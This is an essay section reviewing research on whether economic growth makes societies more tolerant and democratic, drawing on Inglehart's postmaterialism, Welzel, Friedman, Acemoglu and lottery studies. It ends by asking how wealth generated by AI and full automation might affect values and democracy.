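Inglehart started from the idea that people pay most attention to their most important unmet need. A man lost in a desert looks for water first, then food, and then tries to build up reserves. Later he may want expensive things to impress his neighbours. Inglehart thought that many young middle-class Europeans had gone beyond this stage. They had grown up during the long boom after the Second World War and took economic security for granted, so they cared more about belonging, self-expression and intellectual life.

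Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*, calls this the scarcity hypothesis. He combines it with a socialisation hypothesis, that people form their basic priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them. One of his early examples is a miser who grew up poor and keeps hoarding long after becoming rich.

If both hypotheses are true, a society's values change slowly. A boom has little lasting effect on people who are already adults. Their children grow up secure, start voting ten to twenty years later, and gradually replace older, more anxious voters. A long economic decline should have the opposite effect. Values respond to how secure people feel, which depends on the welfare state as well as average income, so Inglehart does not expect oil wealth alone to produce postmaterialists.

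Inglehart compares the scarcity hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility. The more security someone already has, the less she will give up for a little more of it. But on his theory, people mostly keep the priorities of their childhood, even if their circumstances change later. If diminishing marginal utility were the whole explanation, a woman who inherited a fortune at 50 would reorder her priorities that year, and again if she lost the money.

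The two ideas also explain different things, since diminishing marginal utility is about how much better off people become and Inglehart's theory is about which goals they put first. Someone can put freedom first and be miserable about how little of it she has. Inglehart expected the new values to make comfortable young people discontented with their society. He pointed to France, where younger middle-class voters moved to the left after the revolt of May 1968, while the working class on balance moved towards General de Gaulle, who stood for order.

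### How researchers measure values

In early 1970, pollsters asked about 10,400 people in six countries which two of these four goals seemed most desirable:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important political decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Inglehart classed people as materialists if they chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and as postmaterialists if they chose giving people more say in political decisions and protecting free speech. He classed those who chose one goal of each kind as mixed. He at first called the materialists' values "acquisitive".

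| Country, 1970 | Materialist | Postmaterialist |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 30% | 17% |
| Belgium | 32% | 14% |
| Italy | 35% | 13% |
| France | 38% | 11% |
| West Germany | 43% | 10% |
| Britain | 36% | 8% |

There are six possible pairs of goals, so random choices would have put a third of people in the two pure groups. In fact, about half were in them. Part of the excess may only reflect how popular order and low prices were, but Inglehart also found that people who chose one postmaterialist goal were more likely to choose the other.

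A longer version of the question has three lists of four goals, each with two materialist and two postmaterialist ones. It adds goals such as economic growth, strong defence, more say at work and a society in which ideas count. The usual score is the number of postmaterialist goals a person prioritises, from 0 to 5. Researchers leave out the sixth postmaterialist goal, making cities and the countryside more beautiful, because answers to it did not fit the pattern of the others.

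Inglehart later founded the World Values Survey, in which research teams have asked people around the world a common set of questions since 1981. He and his colleagues applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few scales that underlie the answers to many questions, to the countries' average answers. *Exploring the Unknown* reports that two scales accounted for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty questions, and that researchers found the same two scales again when they added 23 countries.

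The first scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. In countries at the traditional end, people tend to consider religion very important, respect authority, take pride in their nation and disapprove of divorce and abortion. Inglehart associates movement along this scale with the change from farming to industry. The second scale runs from survival to self-expression values, and he associates movement along it with the later change from industry to services and knowledge work. The table lists some attitudes associated with the survival end. A correlation of 1 would mean that a country's average answer perfectly predicted its place on the scale.

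| Attitude at the survival end | Correlation with the scale |
|---|---|
| Materialist goals come before postmaterialist ones | 0.87 |
| Men make better political leaders than women | 0.86 |
| Would reject foreigners, homosexuals and people with AIDS as neighbours | 0.81 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Government should ensure that everyone is provided for | 0.69 |
| You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.56 |

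The finding is that tolerance, trust and a desire to take part in politics tend to occur in the same countries, and that these countries tend to be rich. The link between self-expression values and tolerance is not a separate finding, because tolerance is part of what the self-expression scale measures.

People in countries with self-expression values are less inclined to think that the government should provide for everyone. Some of them live in generous welfare states and may feel that their governments already do enough. Even so, premise 3 may depend on secure people voting for more sharing, and this pattern gives little support to that hope.

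### When freedoms become useful

Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked with Inglehart, later replaced self-expression values with what he calls emancipative values. The older method forced the two scales to be uncorrelated. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *World Values Survey*, Welzel dropped this requirement and found that emancipative and secular values were positively correlated.

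His index averages the answers to twelve questions on a scale from 0 to 1. Three concern autonomy, such as whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience. Three concern personal choice (abortion, divorce and homosexuality). Another three concern equality between women and men in work, education and politics, and the last three concern how much say people should have in public life.

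Welzel argues in *Freedom Rising* (2013) that people value a freedom according to how much they can do with it. A farmer with no savings, little schooling and no contacts outside his village gains little from the right to travel, publish or choose a career. He also depends on his relatives to feed him in a bad year, so he can't risk offending them. If he acquires money, education and connections, which Welzel calls action resources, these rights become useful to him and he starts to care about them. Neighbours who have gained the same resources want the same freedoms, so each has a reason to grant them to the others. Eventually they press their government to guarantee these freedoms.

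Welzel treats resources and freedoms as what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. He argues that people turn to freedom because they have come to value it more, whereas Inglehart argues that they do so because they no longer worry about security.

The two explanations usually predict the same thing, since rich people tend to be both secure and capable. They make different predictions about someone who is kept safe and well fed by others but has no money, skills or contacts of her own. Inglehart's theory implies that she would probably be a postmaterialist if she had grown up that way, while Welzel's implies that she would have little use for freedom. If Welzel is right, it matters whether a society distributes its wealth as income that people control or as food and housing that someone else assigns to them.

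### Rich and poor countries, old and young people

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) reports a correlation of 0.64 between a country's income per person and its score for postmaterialism. Income therefore accounts statistically for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in that score between countries. Materialists outnumber postmaterialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while postmaterialists outnumber materialists by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden. Postmaterialism has a correlation of 0.82 with the broader self-expression scale.

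The rest of the variation is partly cultural. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) studied 65 societies containing three-quarters of the world's people and found that economic development goes with a move away from absolute moral rules, but that distinctive cultural traditions persist. A country's growth in wealth is therefore a better guide to the direction in which its values have probably moved than to where they will end up.

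Differences between generations are more informative, because people of different ages in one country share most of its history. In the 1970 surveys, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those under 25. Early critics argued that people become more materialist as they age. If so, the young people of 1970 would have become as materialist as their grandparents, and society as a whole would not have changed.

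Inglehart tested this by following people born in the same years through surveys in the same six countries until 2006. The groups did not become more materialist, and most ended up slightly less so. As the older groups died, postmaterialists went from a quarter as numerous as materialists to slightly more numerous. Inglehart and the political scientist Paul Abramson calculated in a separate analysis of 1970 to 1992 that about nine-tenths of the shift came from younger people replacing older ones. Inglehart found no such gap between the generations in poor countries whose economies had grown little over the previous five decades, which is further evidence that age alone does not produce it.

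Attitudes to women and homosexuality changed over the same period. Inglehart combined surveys from Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. The share of people who agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce fell from 34% in 1990 to 20% in 2006. The share who said that homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. In 1981, 75% of people aged 65 and over held that view, compared with 34% of those aged 18 to 24. Inglehart's evidence on attitudes to foreigners compares countries rather than tracking change over time.

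Generational replacement can't fully explain the change in attitudes to homosexuality. Everyone aged 43 or over in 2006 had already been an adult in 1981, and these people made up more than half of all adults. Even the youngest of them had started at 34%, so if nobody had changed their mind, they would have accounted for at least 17 of the 21 percentage points, and probably more, because older groups had started much higher. Many Europeans almost certainly became more tolerant as adults, which the socialisation hypothesis does not predict. Inglehart accepts that generational replacement is only one of the causes. This is mostly good news for an optimist, because it suggests that attitudes can improve within a lifetime, though adults may also become less tolerant.

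These changes also leave out some victims. Forethought points out that the groups whose treatment improved had protested, gone on strike and persuaded others on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, and industrial farming, which did not exist in 1900, spread while people were becoming more tolerant of one another. The survival scale has no item on cruelty to animals, so a country could reach the top of it without treating animals any better.

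The World Values Survey and the European Values Study ran the latest complete wave of surveys together between 2017 and 2022. It covered over 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that the same two scales have reappeared in successive waves since the early 1980s. As populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, later generations become more secular and put more weight on self-expression. But countries have largely kept their positions relative to one another, so most seem to be moving the same way without the less tolerant ones catching up.

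A newer survey wave is under way. It began in Canada and Thailand in early 2024, and the World Values Survey planned fieldwork elsewhere into 2026. European fieldwork started in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, and the research organisation diaNEOsis has already published results for Greece.

### Doubts about the questions

One of the four goals in the short question is fighting rising prices, so the scores depend on the state of the economy. Inglehart's charts show every generation becoming more materialist when inflation rises. He replies that the generations' scores rise and fall together, and that younger generations stay more postmaterialist throughout. This answers the charge that inflation produced the gap between generations. But because the scores shift with inflation, those from any single year are unreliable, and comparing a country in a year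 of high inflation with another in a calm year can mislead.

Another problem is that no goal on the short list mentions unemployment. The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that someone worried about jobs has no suitable goal to choose and may pick "more say" instead, which makes her look more postmaterialist than she is. Rising unemployment in the early 1980s could therefore have created part of the apparent trend. Clarke and other colleagues later gave Canadians and Germans two versions of the question, one about prices and one about creating jobs, and got different shares of materialists.

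Inglehart and Abramson answered with figures from the critics' own German surveys. Unemployment in 1997 was about 19% in the east and 8% in the west. If unemployment produced false postmaterialists, the east should have had a larger share of postmaterialists, but it had a smaller one (9%, compared with 16%). Easterners had also grown up poorer and under a dictatorship, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unemployment. It suggests, though, that any distortion from unemployment is smaller than the effect of the other differences between the regions.

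Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic conditions during people's youth had no significant effect on their later answers, and that younger people scored higher because they had more education. Inglehart and Abramson replied that long schooling is itself a sign of a secure childhood. They noted that better-educated people were more postmaterialist even among Germans schooled under the Nazis and Italians schooled under Mussolini, who were not taught democratic values. But education could change people in ways unrelated to the official curriculum, for instance by exposing them to a wider range of people and ideas. On Duch and Taylor's view, abundance would make people more tolerant only if it led them to study longer.

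Researchers have also questioned whether the answers express lasting values. The political scientist Jan van Deth followed 569 Dutch people from 1974 to 1979 and found that most of those who began as materialists or postmaterialists had become mixed. A third round of interviews in 1985 let him better separate real change from careless answers, and he concluded that the underlying values were remarkably stable.

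Another dispute is over whether surveys should make people rank goals. Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis surveyed Australians and let them rate each goal separately instead. People who rated materialist goals highly tended to rate postmaterialist ones highly too, and the link with age disappeared. Inglehart replied that nearly everyone likes all the goals, and that people can rush through a long list of ratings and approve of everything. Politics often requires a choice between good things, and only a ranking shows what people would choose.

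That is a fair defence of rankings as a measure of priorities, but a ranking can't show whether people care more about free speech or only less about prices, since either change would move free speech up the list. The questions about women's jobs and homosexuality avoid this problem because they ask about one thing at a time, and they are more relevant to premise 4. Scott Flanagan, a specialist on Japan, argued for decades that the index mixes economic worries with a separate change from authoritarian to libertarian values. Inglehart accepts that analysts can split the index this way but prefers to treat it as a single scale. If Flanagan is right, a society could stop worrying about money and remain just as authoritarian.

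Comparisons between cultures are harder still. A Russian review article, *World Values Survey*, says that the data are limited because cultures interpret the same values differently. Translation can also change a question's meaning. One of the twelve goals is a less impersonal and more humane society, but the Japanese wording translates back into English as a society with more harmonious human relations, which could appeal to a strict traditionalist.

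Welzel and Inglehart have replied to criticism of this kind that the answers don't need to fit together in the same way in every country. They think what matters is whether a country's average predicts things outside the survey. Country averages on the self-expression scale have a correlation of 0.85 with a United Nations measure of women's share of seats in parliament, senior jobs and pay. This is good evidence that the scale captures something real about the treatment of women. It is weaker evidence about other groups, because a scale that includes several questions about women's role could predict women's position well but the treatment of foreigners badly.

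### Does tolerance need growth?

Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, offers a rival explanation in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He thinks that people become more tolerant when their incomes are rising, not merely high. People judge how they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. They can't all do better than one another, but most can do better than they did before if the economy grows. In Friedman's view, people who feel they are getting ahead of their own past care less about outdoing their neighbours and are less inclined to resist the progress of immigrants, minorities or the poor. When incomes stagnate, people defend their rank because it is the only comfort they have left.

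Much of his evidence is historical. In the United States, laws enforcing racial segregation followed hard times in the 1880s and 1890s, while civil rights laws came during the rapid growth of the 1960s. He acknowledges that the Great Depression does not fit, because Americans responded by giving the poor more help.

Both theories fit the decades after 1945, when Western Europe was secure by historical standards and growing fast. They make different predictions for poor countries that grow fast and rich ones that stop growing.

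In the mid-2000s China's economy was growing by about 10% a year and India's by about 7%, yet Inglehart placed both countries in a phase of rising materialism. By his account, most Western Europeans had seen little or no rise in real income for two decades. Friedman's theory would predict a retreat from tolerant values there. The youngest adults were no more postmaterialist than those born just after the war, and perhaps slightly less, but attitudes to homosexuality and to women's jobs kept improving. This is only modest evidence for Inglehart's theory, because economic growth in Western Europe had slowed without stopping, and neither theory gives an exact timescale for changes in values.

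The disagreement matters for the long run because growth can't continue forever. If Inglehart is right, tolerance should last after the economy reaches its physical limits, for as long as people feel secure. On Friedman's theory, tolerance would lose its main support within a generation or so, once nobody could remember being poorer. Society could then become as resentful as any other stagnant one, even if it were the richest in history.

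A society that took Friedman's argument seriously could deliberately slow its growth. At 2% a year, growth could continue for about a thousand years before wealth had risen a billionfold, compared with 79 years at 30%, though a slow society might lose ground to faster rivals. Alternatively, it could let individuals keep getting richer after the economy had stopped growing, by paying everyone an income that rose by 2% with each year of age. Everyone would then be better off each year than the year before, and a 100-year-old would receive about five times as much as a 20-year-old. This would work less well if people lived for thousands of years, since the oldest would end up with almost everything. The young might also compare themselves with the old instead of with their own past.

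## Is it wealth that makes societies tolerant, and can the change reverse?

Inglehart and Friedman disagree about whether security or growth makes people tolerant, but both assume that the economy changes first and values follow. Tolerance might instead help a country grow rich, since a society makes better use of its talent when it lets women, minorities and dissenters work and publish freely. Or something else might produce both wealth and tolerance. Long schooling can make people more productive and more open-minded, and courts that restrain a ruler protect investors as well as unpopular minorities. If schools or courts are the real cause, there is no particular reason to expect a country that became rich without them to become tolerant.

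### Does income bring democracy?

Economists have tested whether wealth leads to democracy, or the reverse, more thoroughly than they have tested the link between wealth and other social changes. Democracies can be intolerant, but democracy matters here because the abundance argument also depends on voters keeping enough power to claim a share of the wealth.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, point out that the United States could be both richer and more democratic than Colombia because of their different histories. A better test is whether Colombia becomes more democratic after its own income rises. They applied this test to 150 countries, using data for every fifth year from 1960 to 2000 and the equation

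d = αd₋₁ + γy₋₁ + δ + μ

Here *d* is a country's democracy score, from 0 to 1, *y* is the logarithm of its income per person, and the subscript −1 means five years earlier. The constant δ differs between countries and accounts for whatever doesn't change about a country, such as its colonial past. The constant μ differs between years and accounts for worldwide trends. The effect of income is γ.

Without δ, the estimate of γ is 0.072 (standard error 0.010). With δ, it drops to 0.010 (standard error 0.035), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because democracy tends to persist, the long-run effect is γ/(1 − α). A tenfold rise in income would eventually add 0.56 to a country's score in the estimate without δ, slightly more than the gap between Colombia and the United States, but 0.04 in the estimate with δ.

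The second estimate is imprecise, and a range of two standard errors around it reaches 0.08, just high enough to include the first. But other methods gave negative estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues also looked at changes in income that had little to do with a country's politics, such as those caused by booms and slumps among its trading partners, and again found no effect on democracy. They also found no effect between 1900 and 2000 in the 37 countries with long enough records.

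Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew most also became the most democratic, so income might promote democracy very slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer the explanation that countries took different paths at a few turning points, such as colonisation, and that some of these paths led to both wealth and democracy. Among former colonies, the 500-year relationship disappears once they account for the date of independence, early limits on rulers and population density before Europeans arrived.

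*Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the original method was bound to produce insignificant results, and that a small change to the estimation reveals a strong effect of income. The criticism has some merit, because including separate constants for each country and each year removes much of the variation in income. If democracy follows income only over generations, little of the effect will be left to detect.

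Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, instead let the effect of income on democracy differ between countries and found significant effects that depended on colonial history and early institutions. In the version published in 2014, higher income made countries that had never been colonies more democratic and former colonies less so, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average. If that is right, wealth can strengthen whatever political system a country already has.

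Wealth might still protect democracies that already exist. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi observed in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, when its income was about $6,000 per person in 1985 prices. But rich democracies may have had other advantages from the start. Acemoglu and his co-authors found no evidence that higher income prevents democracies from turning into dictatorships in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, a follow-up to their own earlier paper.

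### Which came first, wealth or tolerance?

Surveys of values began too late to show whether people became tolerant before or after their countries became rich. In *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020) got around this by using people's decade of birth to estimate what values were before the surveys began. If people form their values when young and keep them, the answers that Swedes born in the 1920s gave in 1990 roughly show what young Swedes thought before the Second World War.

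They applied this to 476,583 people in 109 countries and reduced 64 survey questions to two scales. One, secular-rationality, reflects political activity, respect for individual rights and low religiosity. The other, cosmopolitanism, reflects trust in outsiders and in people who break social norms, including willingness to have neighbours who are foreign, gay or of another race. This second scale is closer to what premise 4 requires. The researchers then tested whether each scale predicted income, democracy, schooling and life expectancy 10, 20 and 30 years later, and whether those outcomes predicted the scales.

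Secular values came before growth in income and schooling, and cosmopolitan values came before democracy. Neither income nor life expectancy predicted either kind of value. The life expectancy result counts against Inglehart's view that security makes people tolerant, since a long life is a fair sign of security. Ruck and colleagues suggest that these values arose in Western Europe, for unknown reasons, and spread most easily to countries with similar languages and cultures.

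The result depends heavily on using people's birth decades to date their values. Many Europeans became more tolerant of homosexuality as adults, so the views of an 80-year-old in 1990 were probably not the ones she held at 20. Ruck and colleagues reply that the differences between birth decades stay stable from survey to survey, and that in simulations slow changes across a whole society did not make the method unreliable. But people who live to 80 are richer and healthier than those who don't, and migrants bring values from elsewhere. The findings on democracy are also fragile, because when the researchers replaced the cosmopolitan scale with any one of its main components, that component predicted later income better than it predicted later democracy.

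Even so, neither this study nor the work on democracy found that rising income comes first, although they use different methods and different data.

### What happens to people who suddenly get money?

Lotteries come close to an ideal experiment, because chance decides which players become rich. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The questionnaire did not mention lotteries. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each $100,000 of winnings changed support for various proposals and trust in other people.

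| Proposal or attitude | Change per $100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bring back the wealth tax | −0.057 | −0.084 to −0.030 |
| Bring back the inheritance tax | −0.036 | −0.065 to −0.007 |
| Reduce inequality | −0.021 | −0.054 to 0.012 |
| Take fewer refugees | 0.006 | −0.023 to 0.035 |
| Cut foreign aid | −0.010 | −0.043 to 0.023 |
| Promote gender equality | 0.005 | −0.026 to 0.036 |
| Trust in other people | −0.008 | −0.039 to 0.023 |

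Winners turned against taxes that they might have to pay, but their other attitudes barely changed. The foreign aid result is also relevant to the budget mechanism in premise 4, because winners could better afford to help foreigners but did not detectably increase their support for government aid. The survey didn't cover their private giving.

A prize of $100,000, spread over 20 years, adds only about $6,000 a year. If the effects grow in proportion to the prize, $1 million could make winners anywhere from 0.23 standard deviations more welcoming to refugees to 0.35 less welcoming, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect of great wealth in either direction. British lottery winners moved to the political right and became more likely to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the country's wealth.

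Swedes are secure even without a prize, so money might change attitudes more among people who are short of it. In an American trial described in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payments did not significantly change people's party loyalties, policy opinions or support for democracy. Recipients felt about 2 points warmer towards other racial groups on a scale from 0 to 100. But they warmed to their own group by about as much and thought better of their state's governor, so OpenResearch suspects that the money simply put them in a better mood.

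The academic paper on the trial, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, also reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for government help. If AI leaves many people without work, that attitude would make it harder to share the abundance with everyone.

All these results are consistent with Inglehart's theory, which is about people who grow up in a secure society. In these experiments, adults received money while their neighbours' circumstances stayed the same. Brännlund's team also studied winners' children, but only looked at whether they voted or ran for office, and found no effect. The experiments do count against the idea that people become kinder soon after they become richer. If wealth does make societies more tolerant, it probably does so over a generation or more, through schools, laws and the example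 of other people.

### Are countries growing apart?

World Values Survey data from 76 countries show that national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022, most of all on tolerance and obedience. Differences between countries grew on 27 of 40 questions. The spread of national averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. This is evidence against the idea that wealth reliably produces tolerance, because countries that became rich should then have come to resemble those that were already rich.

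Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. More often, one country changed faster than another. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. The table shows how justifiable people thought homosexuality was, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

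| Place | Around 2000 | Around 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 | +0.25 |
| Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 | +0.15 |

Hong Kong became more tolerant too, as an optimist would expect. But the gap between it and Canada grew by half although their incomes rose together, and Hong Kong in 2020 was still less tolerant than Canada had been at half the income. Rich countries still resemble one another more than they resemble poor ones. Over the same four decades, however, being neighbours became a stronger predictor of similar values, and by the latest surveys sharing a religion had too. The divergence has slowed since the earlier surveys.

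Societies can diverge without tolerance falling worldwide. The 2025 study *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of daily life and found that the rules had generally relaxed.

### Backlash within rich countries

Tolerance can also decline in a country that stays rich. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris argued that the spread of liberal values had provoked a reaction. As these values became the majority view, many older, more religious and less educated people came to feel like strangers in their own country, and some turned to authoritarian populists such as Donald Trump. Older people are more likely to vote, so they can win elections even while their share of the population shrinks. Inglehart and Norris thought immigration and stagnant wages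 had strengthened the reaction.

If the backlash comes mainly from older generations, it should fade as they die. But the political scientist Armin Schäfer re-examined the European data and found smaller differences between generations than the theory requires, and no sign that the oldest voters were the most likely to support populist parties.

Generational change alone doesn't explain recent shifts in American opinion either. According to Gallup, support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Support among all Americans fell only from 71% to 68%, so this was more a split between the parties than a general decline. The country did not become poorer in those three years, and few of its voters were replaced by new ones. Party leaders and the media probably changed people's minds, which they can do at any level of income.

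Wealth may even sharpen some disagreements. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, found that opinion is more divided in poor countries on economics, gender equality and immigration, but more divided in rich ones on abortion and divorce. Most people in poor countries take the conservative side on those two issues, while rich countries have many people on both sides.

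Dissatisfaction with democracy has grown too. The Pew Research Center found that in 2017 about half of adults in a typical rich country were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, and in 2025 64% were. Being rich has not been enough to keep people in these countries content with their institutions. This doesn't mean they prefer dictatorship, since people can also be dissatisfied because they want more democracy.

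### Do rich countries behave more humanely?

People can give more tolerant answers in surveys without treating anyone better. Ruck and colleagues found that secular-rational people, who respect individual rights more, score lower on cooperative attitudes such as willingness to pay taxes. Government conduct is a stricter test of tolerance than a survey, because governments have to spend money or lose votes to treat people better.

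Foreign aid is the most direct measure of what rich societies will pay to help strangers. According to the OECD, donor governments gave about 0.5% of their countries' combined national income in 1960, about 0.2% around 2000, 0.37% in 2023 and 0.33% in 2024. They spent part of the recent money at home, since governments may count the first year's cost of housing refugees as aid. Much deeper cuts followed. The United States, until then the largest donor, closed its aid agency in 2025, and Britain decided to cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 so it could spend more on defence.

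Average incomes in these countries have roughly tripled since 1960, so a country whose aid fell from 0.5% of national income then to 0.33% now spends about twice as much per person on aid. Governments, like private donors, don't behave like people who have satisfied their own wants and give away the rest. Giving also varies widely among the richest countries. In 2024 Norway gave about 1% of its national income and the United States gave 0.22%.

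Imprisonment in the United States shows that a country can become harsher as it grows richer. Forethought cites rising incarceration as an example of moral regress. American state and federal prisons held fewer than 100 people per 100,000 residents in 1970, about 500 in 2008 and about 350 in 2022. While this rate was rising fastest, Americans were becoming more accepting of interracial marriage, working women and gay people. Crime had risen sharply before the prison population did, and voters wanted protection from it, which fits Inglehart's idea that insecurity makes people less generous. But crime then fell for more than a decade while the prison population kept growing.

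Refugee admissions vary even more with politics. The United States admitted about 207,000 refugees in 1980. For the year beginning in October 2025 it set a limit of 7,500, although its income per person had about doubled since 1980. Germany took in nearly 900,000 asylum seekers in 2015. Low- and middle-income countries host nearly three-quarters of the world's refugees, mainly because most people who flee go no further than a neighbouring country.

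### Over what range of incomes does the claim hold?

The claim that getting richer makes societies more humane is most plausible at low incomes, where more money means that people stop fearing hunger and can send their children to school. The gap in tolerance between poor and rich countries is large and has lasted for decades. But even at low incomes, the evidence that higher income causes greater tolerance is weak, and culture and institutions could account for much of the gap.

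Among countries that are already rich, income explains little of the variation in tolerance or aid. At the same income, Canada and Hong Kong differ greatly in tolerance, and Norway and the United States differ greatly in how much aid they give. Hardly any countries have an income above about $100,000 per person, a level that world output per person would reach after only a sevenfold rise. The lottery studies are the closest evidence on the effects of higher incomes, and they give no sign that more money makes secure people more humane.

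This does less damage to the weak form of premise 4 than it might seem to. As with private giving, even a small fixed share of a vastly larger economy would pay for a lot of help, so aid at 0.33% of income could end extreme poverty without anyone becoming kinder. But aid would not protect people whose neighbours want them imprisoned or expelled, and for them the optimist needs values to improve for some reason other than wealth.

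## Would wealth made by AI change values in the same way?

Countries that became rich and tolerant did so while most of their adults worked for a living. As incomes rose, people also stayed in school longer, did different kinds of jobs, gained power over employers and governments, and dealt more with foreigners. AI could raise incomes a hundredfold without any of these other changes, so whether the second mechanism in premise 4 would work depends on whether higher incomes or the other changes made people tolerant.

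### Five possible causes

Inglehart proposed that values change when people feel secure. People would still feel secure after automation if they trusted that their income would continue. A public dividend might feel safer than a wage, since no employer could take it away. But a government could, and people with no way to earn a living would have more to fear from losing the dividend than a worker has from losing one job.

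Education might not last. Parents and governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn and produce more, and that reason would disappear. But teaching would become very cheap, and people would have time to study for pleasure. Whether education lasts matters most if Duch and Taylor are right that schooling, rather than security, changes people's values.

Work that needs judgement may also shape values. The American sociologist Melvin Kohn found that men whose jobs let them make their own decisions wanted their children to think for themselves, while closely supervised men put more weight on obedience. Full automation would end both kinds of job. People could still get some practice at making decisions by running a club or directing AI assistants, but nobody would have to do either.

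Workers would almost certainly lose their bargaining power. Employers and rulers have often granted rights to people who could stop production or refuse to fight, but people without jobs cannot stop production by striking.

The remaining possible explanation is pressure to conform. Forethought suggests that countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. One of its examples of outside pressure changing moral views is the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Countries with AI would still want peace and foreign minerals, so this pressure would probably continue. Its direction would depend on which country was strongest. If the leading AI power were a dictatorship, other countries might conform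 by becoming less liberal.

### Values that suit an economy

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy largely determines what its members value. Hunter-gatherers move often and own little, so they tend to resist anyone who claims to outrank them. Farming societies relied on people who would work for landowners and obey, and most of their members accepted kings, forced labour and the rule of men over women. Economies that burn fossil fuels do better with educated workers who can change jobs and customers who have money, and their members have come to prefer equality and dislike violence. Morris thinks competition drives this, because societies whose values suit their source of energy outgrow the others.

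Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union burned fossil fuels too, so societies with the same energy source can have very different politics. Still, if Morris is roughly right, automation would remove one support for liberal values, because a country's output would hardly depend on whether its citizens were free, educated or equal. Output would hardly depend on their obedience either, so his theory doesn't imply a return to the values of farming societies.

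*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) is more pessimistic. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred nearly all were dictatorships. The democracies of ancient Greece lasted only a few centuries. Garfinkel explains the recent rise of democracy with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites resist democracy until they become less afraid of how people would vote or more afraid of a revolt.

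Industrialization made elites fear voters less and unrest more. Peasants can divide a landowner's fields among themselves, but workers can't divide a car factory, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from some of what voters demand, such as public schools. Unrest became more dangerous to elites because people lived in cities where they could gather, served in mass armies and worked in supply chains that were easy to disrupt.

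Full automation would undo most of this. Machines could replace strikers and soldiers, and might suppress protests better than police can. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because the many people living on welfare payments could demand a much larger share without disrupting production or taking anything the owners had earned by working. Garfinkel thinks there is roughly a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last.

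A reader objected to Garfinkel that some trends that last two centuries continue for much longer, as the spread of Christianity and Islam did, and that nobody has counted how often this happens. Garfinkel agreed that a count would be useful. Optimists can also reply that his theory mainly explains why elites gave people the vote. People in today's democracies will still have the vote when automation begins, and they could use it to decide who controls the machines before they lose their power to strike.

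### When being rich or safe is enough

Robin Hanson's theory of values gives the abundance argument more support. He thinks that farming, unlike foraging, didn't suit human nature, so farming communities had to use religion, shame and the fear of hunger to make people work hard, obey and stay faithful. As people get richer, these pressures weaken and people return to something closer to forager life, with more leisure, travel, sexual freedom and equality. This explanation doesn't depend on people having jobs, so wealth made by AI should continue the trend for as long as people stay individually rich. Hanson expects values to move back toward those of farmers among digital workers who earn barely enough to keep running.

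More recently, however, Hanson has warned of cultural drift. In the past there were thousands of small, poor cultures, and those whose customs led to famine or defeat disappeared. Today's cultures are few, large and rich, and hardly any die out. Their customs change quickly, and little removes the harmful ones, among which he counts very low birth rates. More wealth would weaken this selection further. Wealth would then allow people to be tolerant without giving them any particular reason to stay tolerant.

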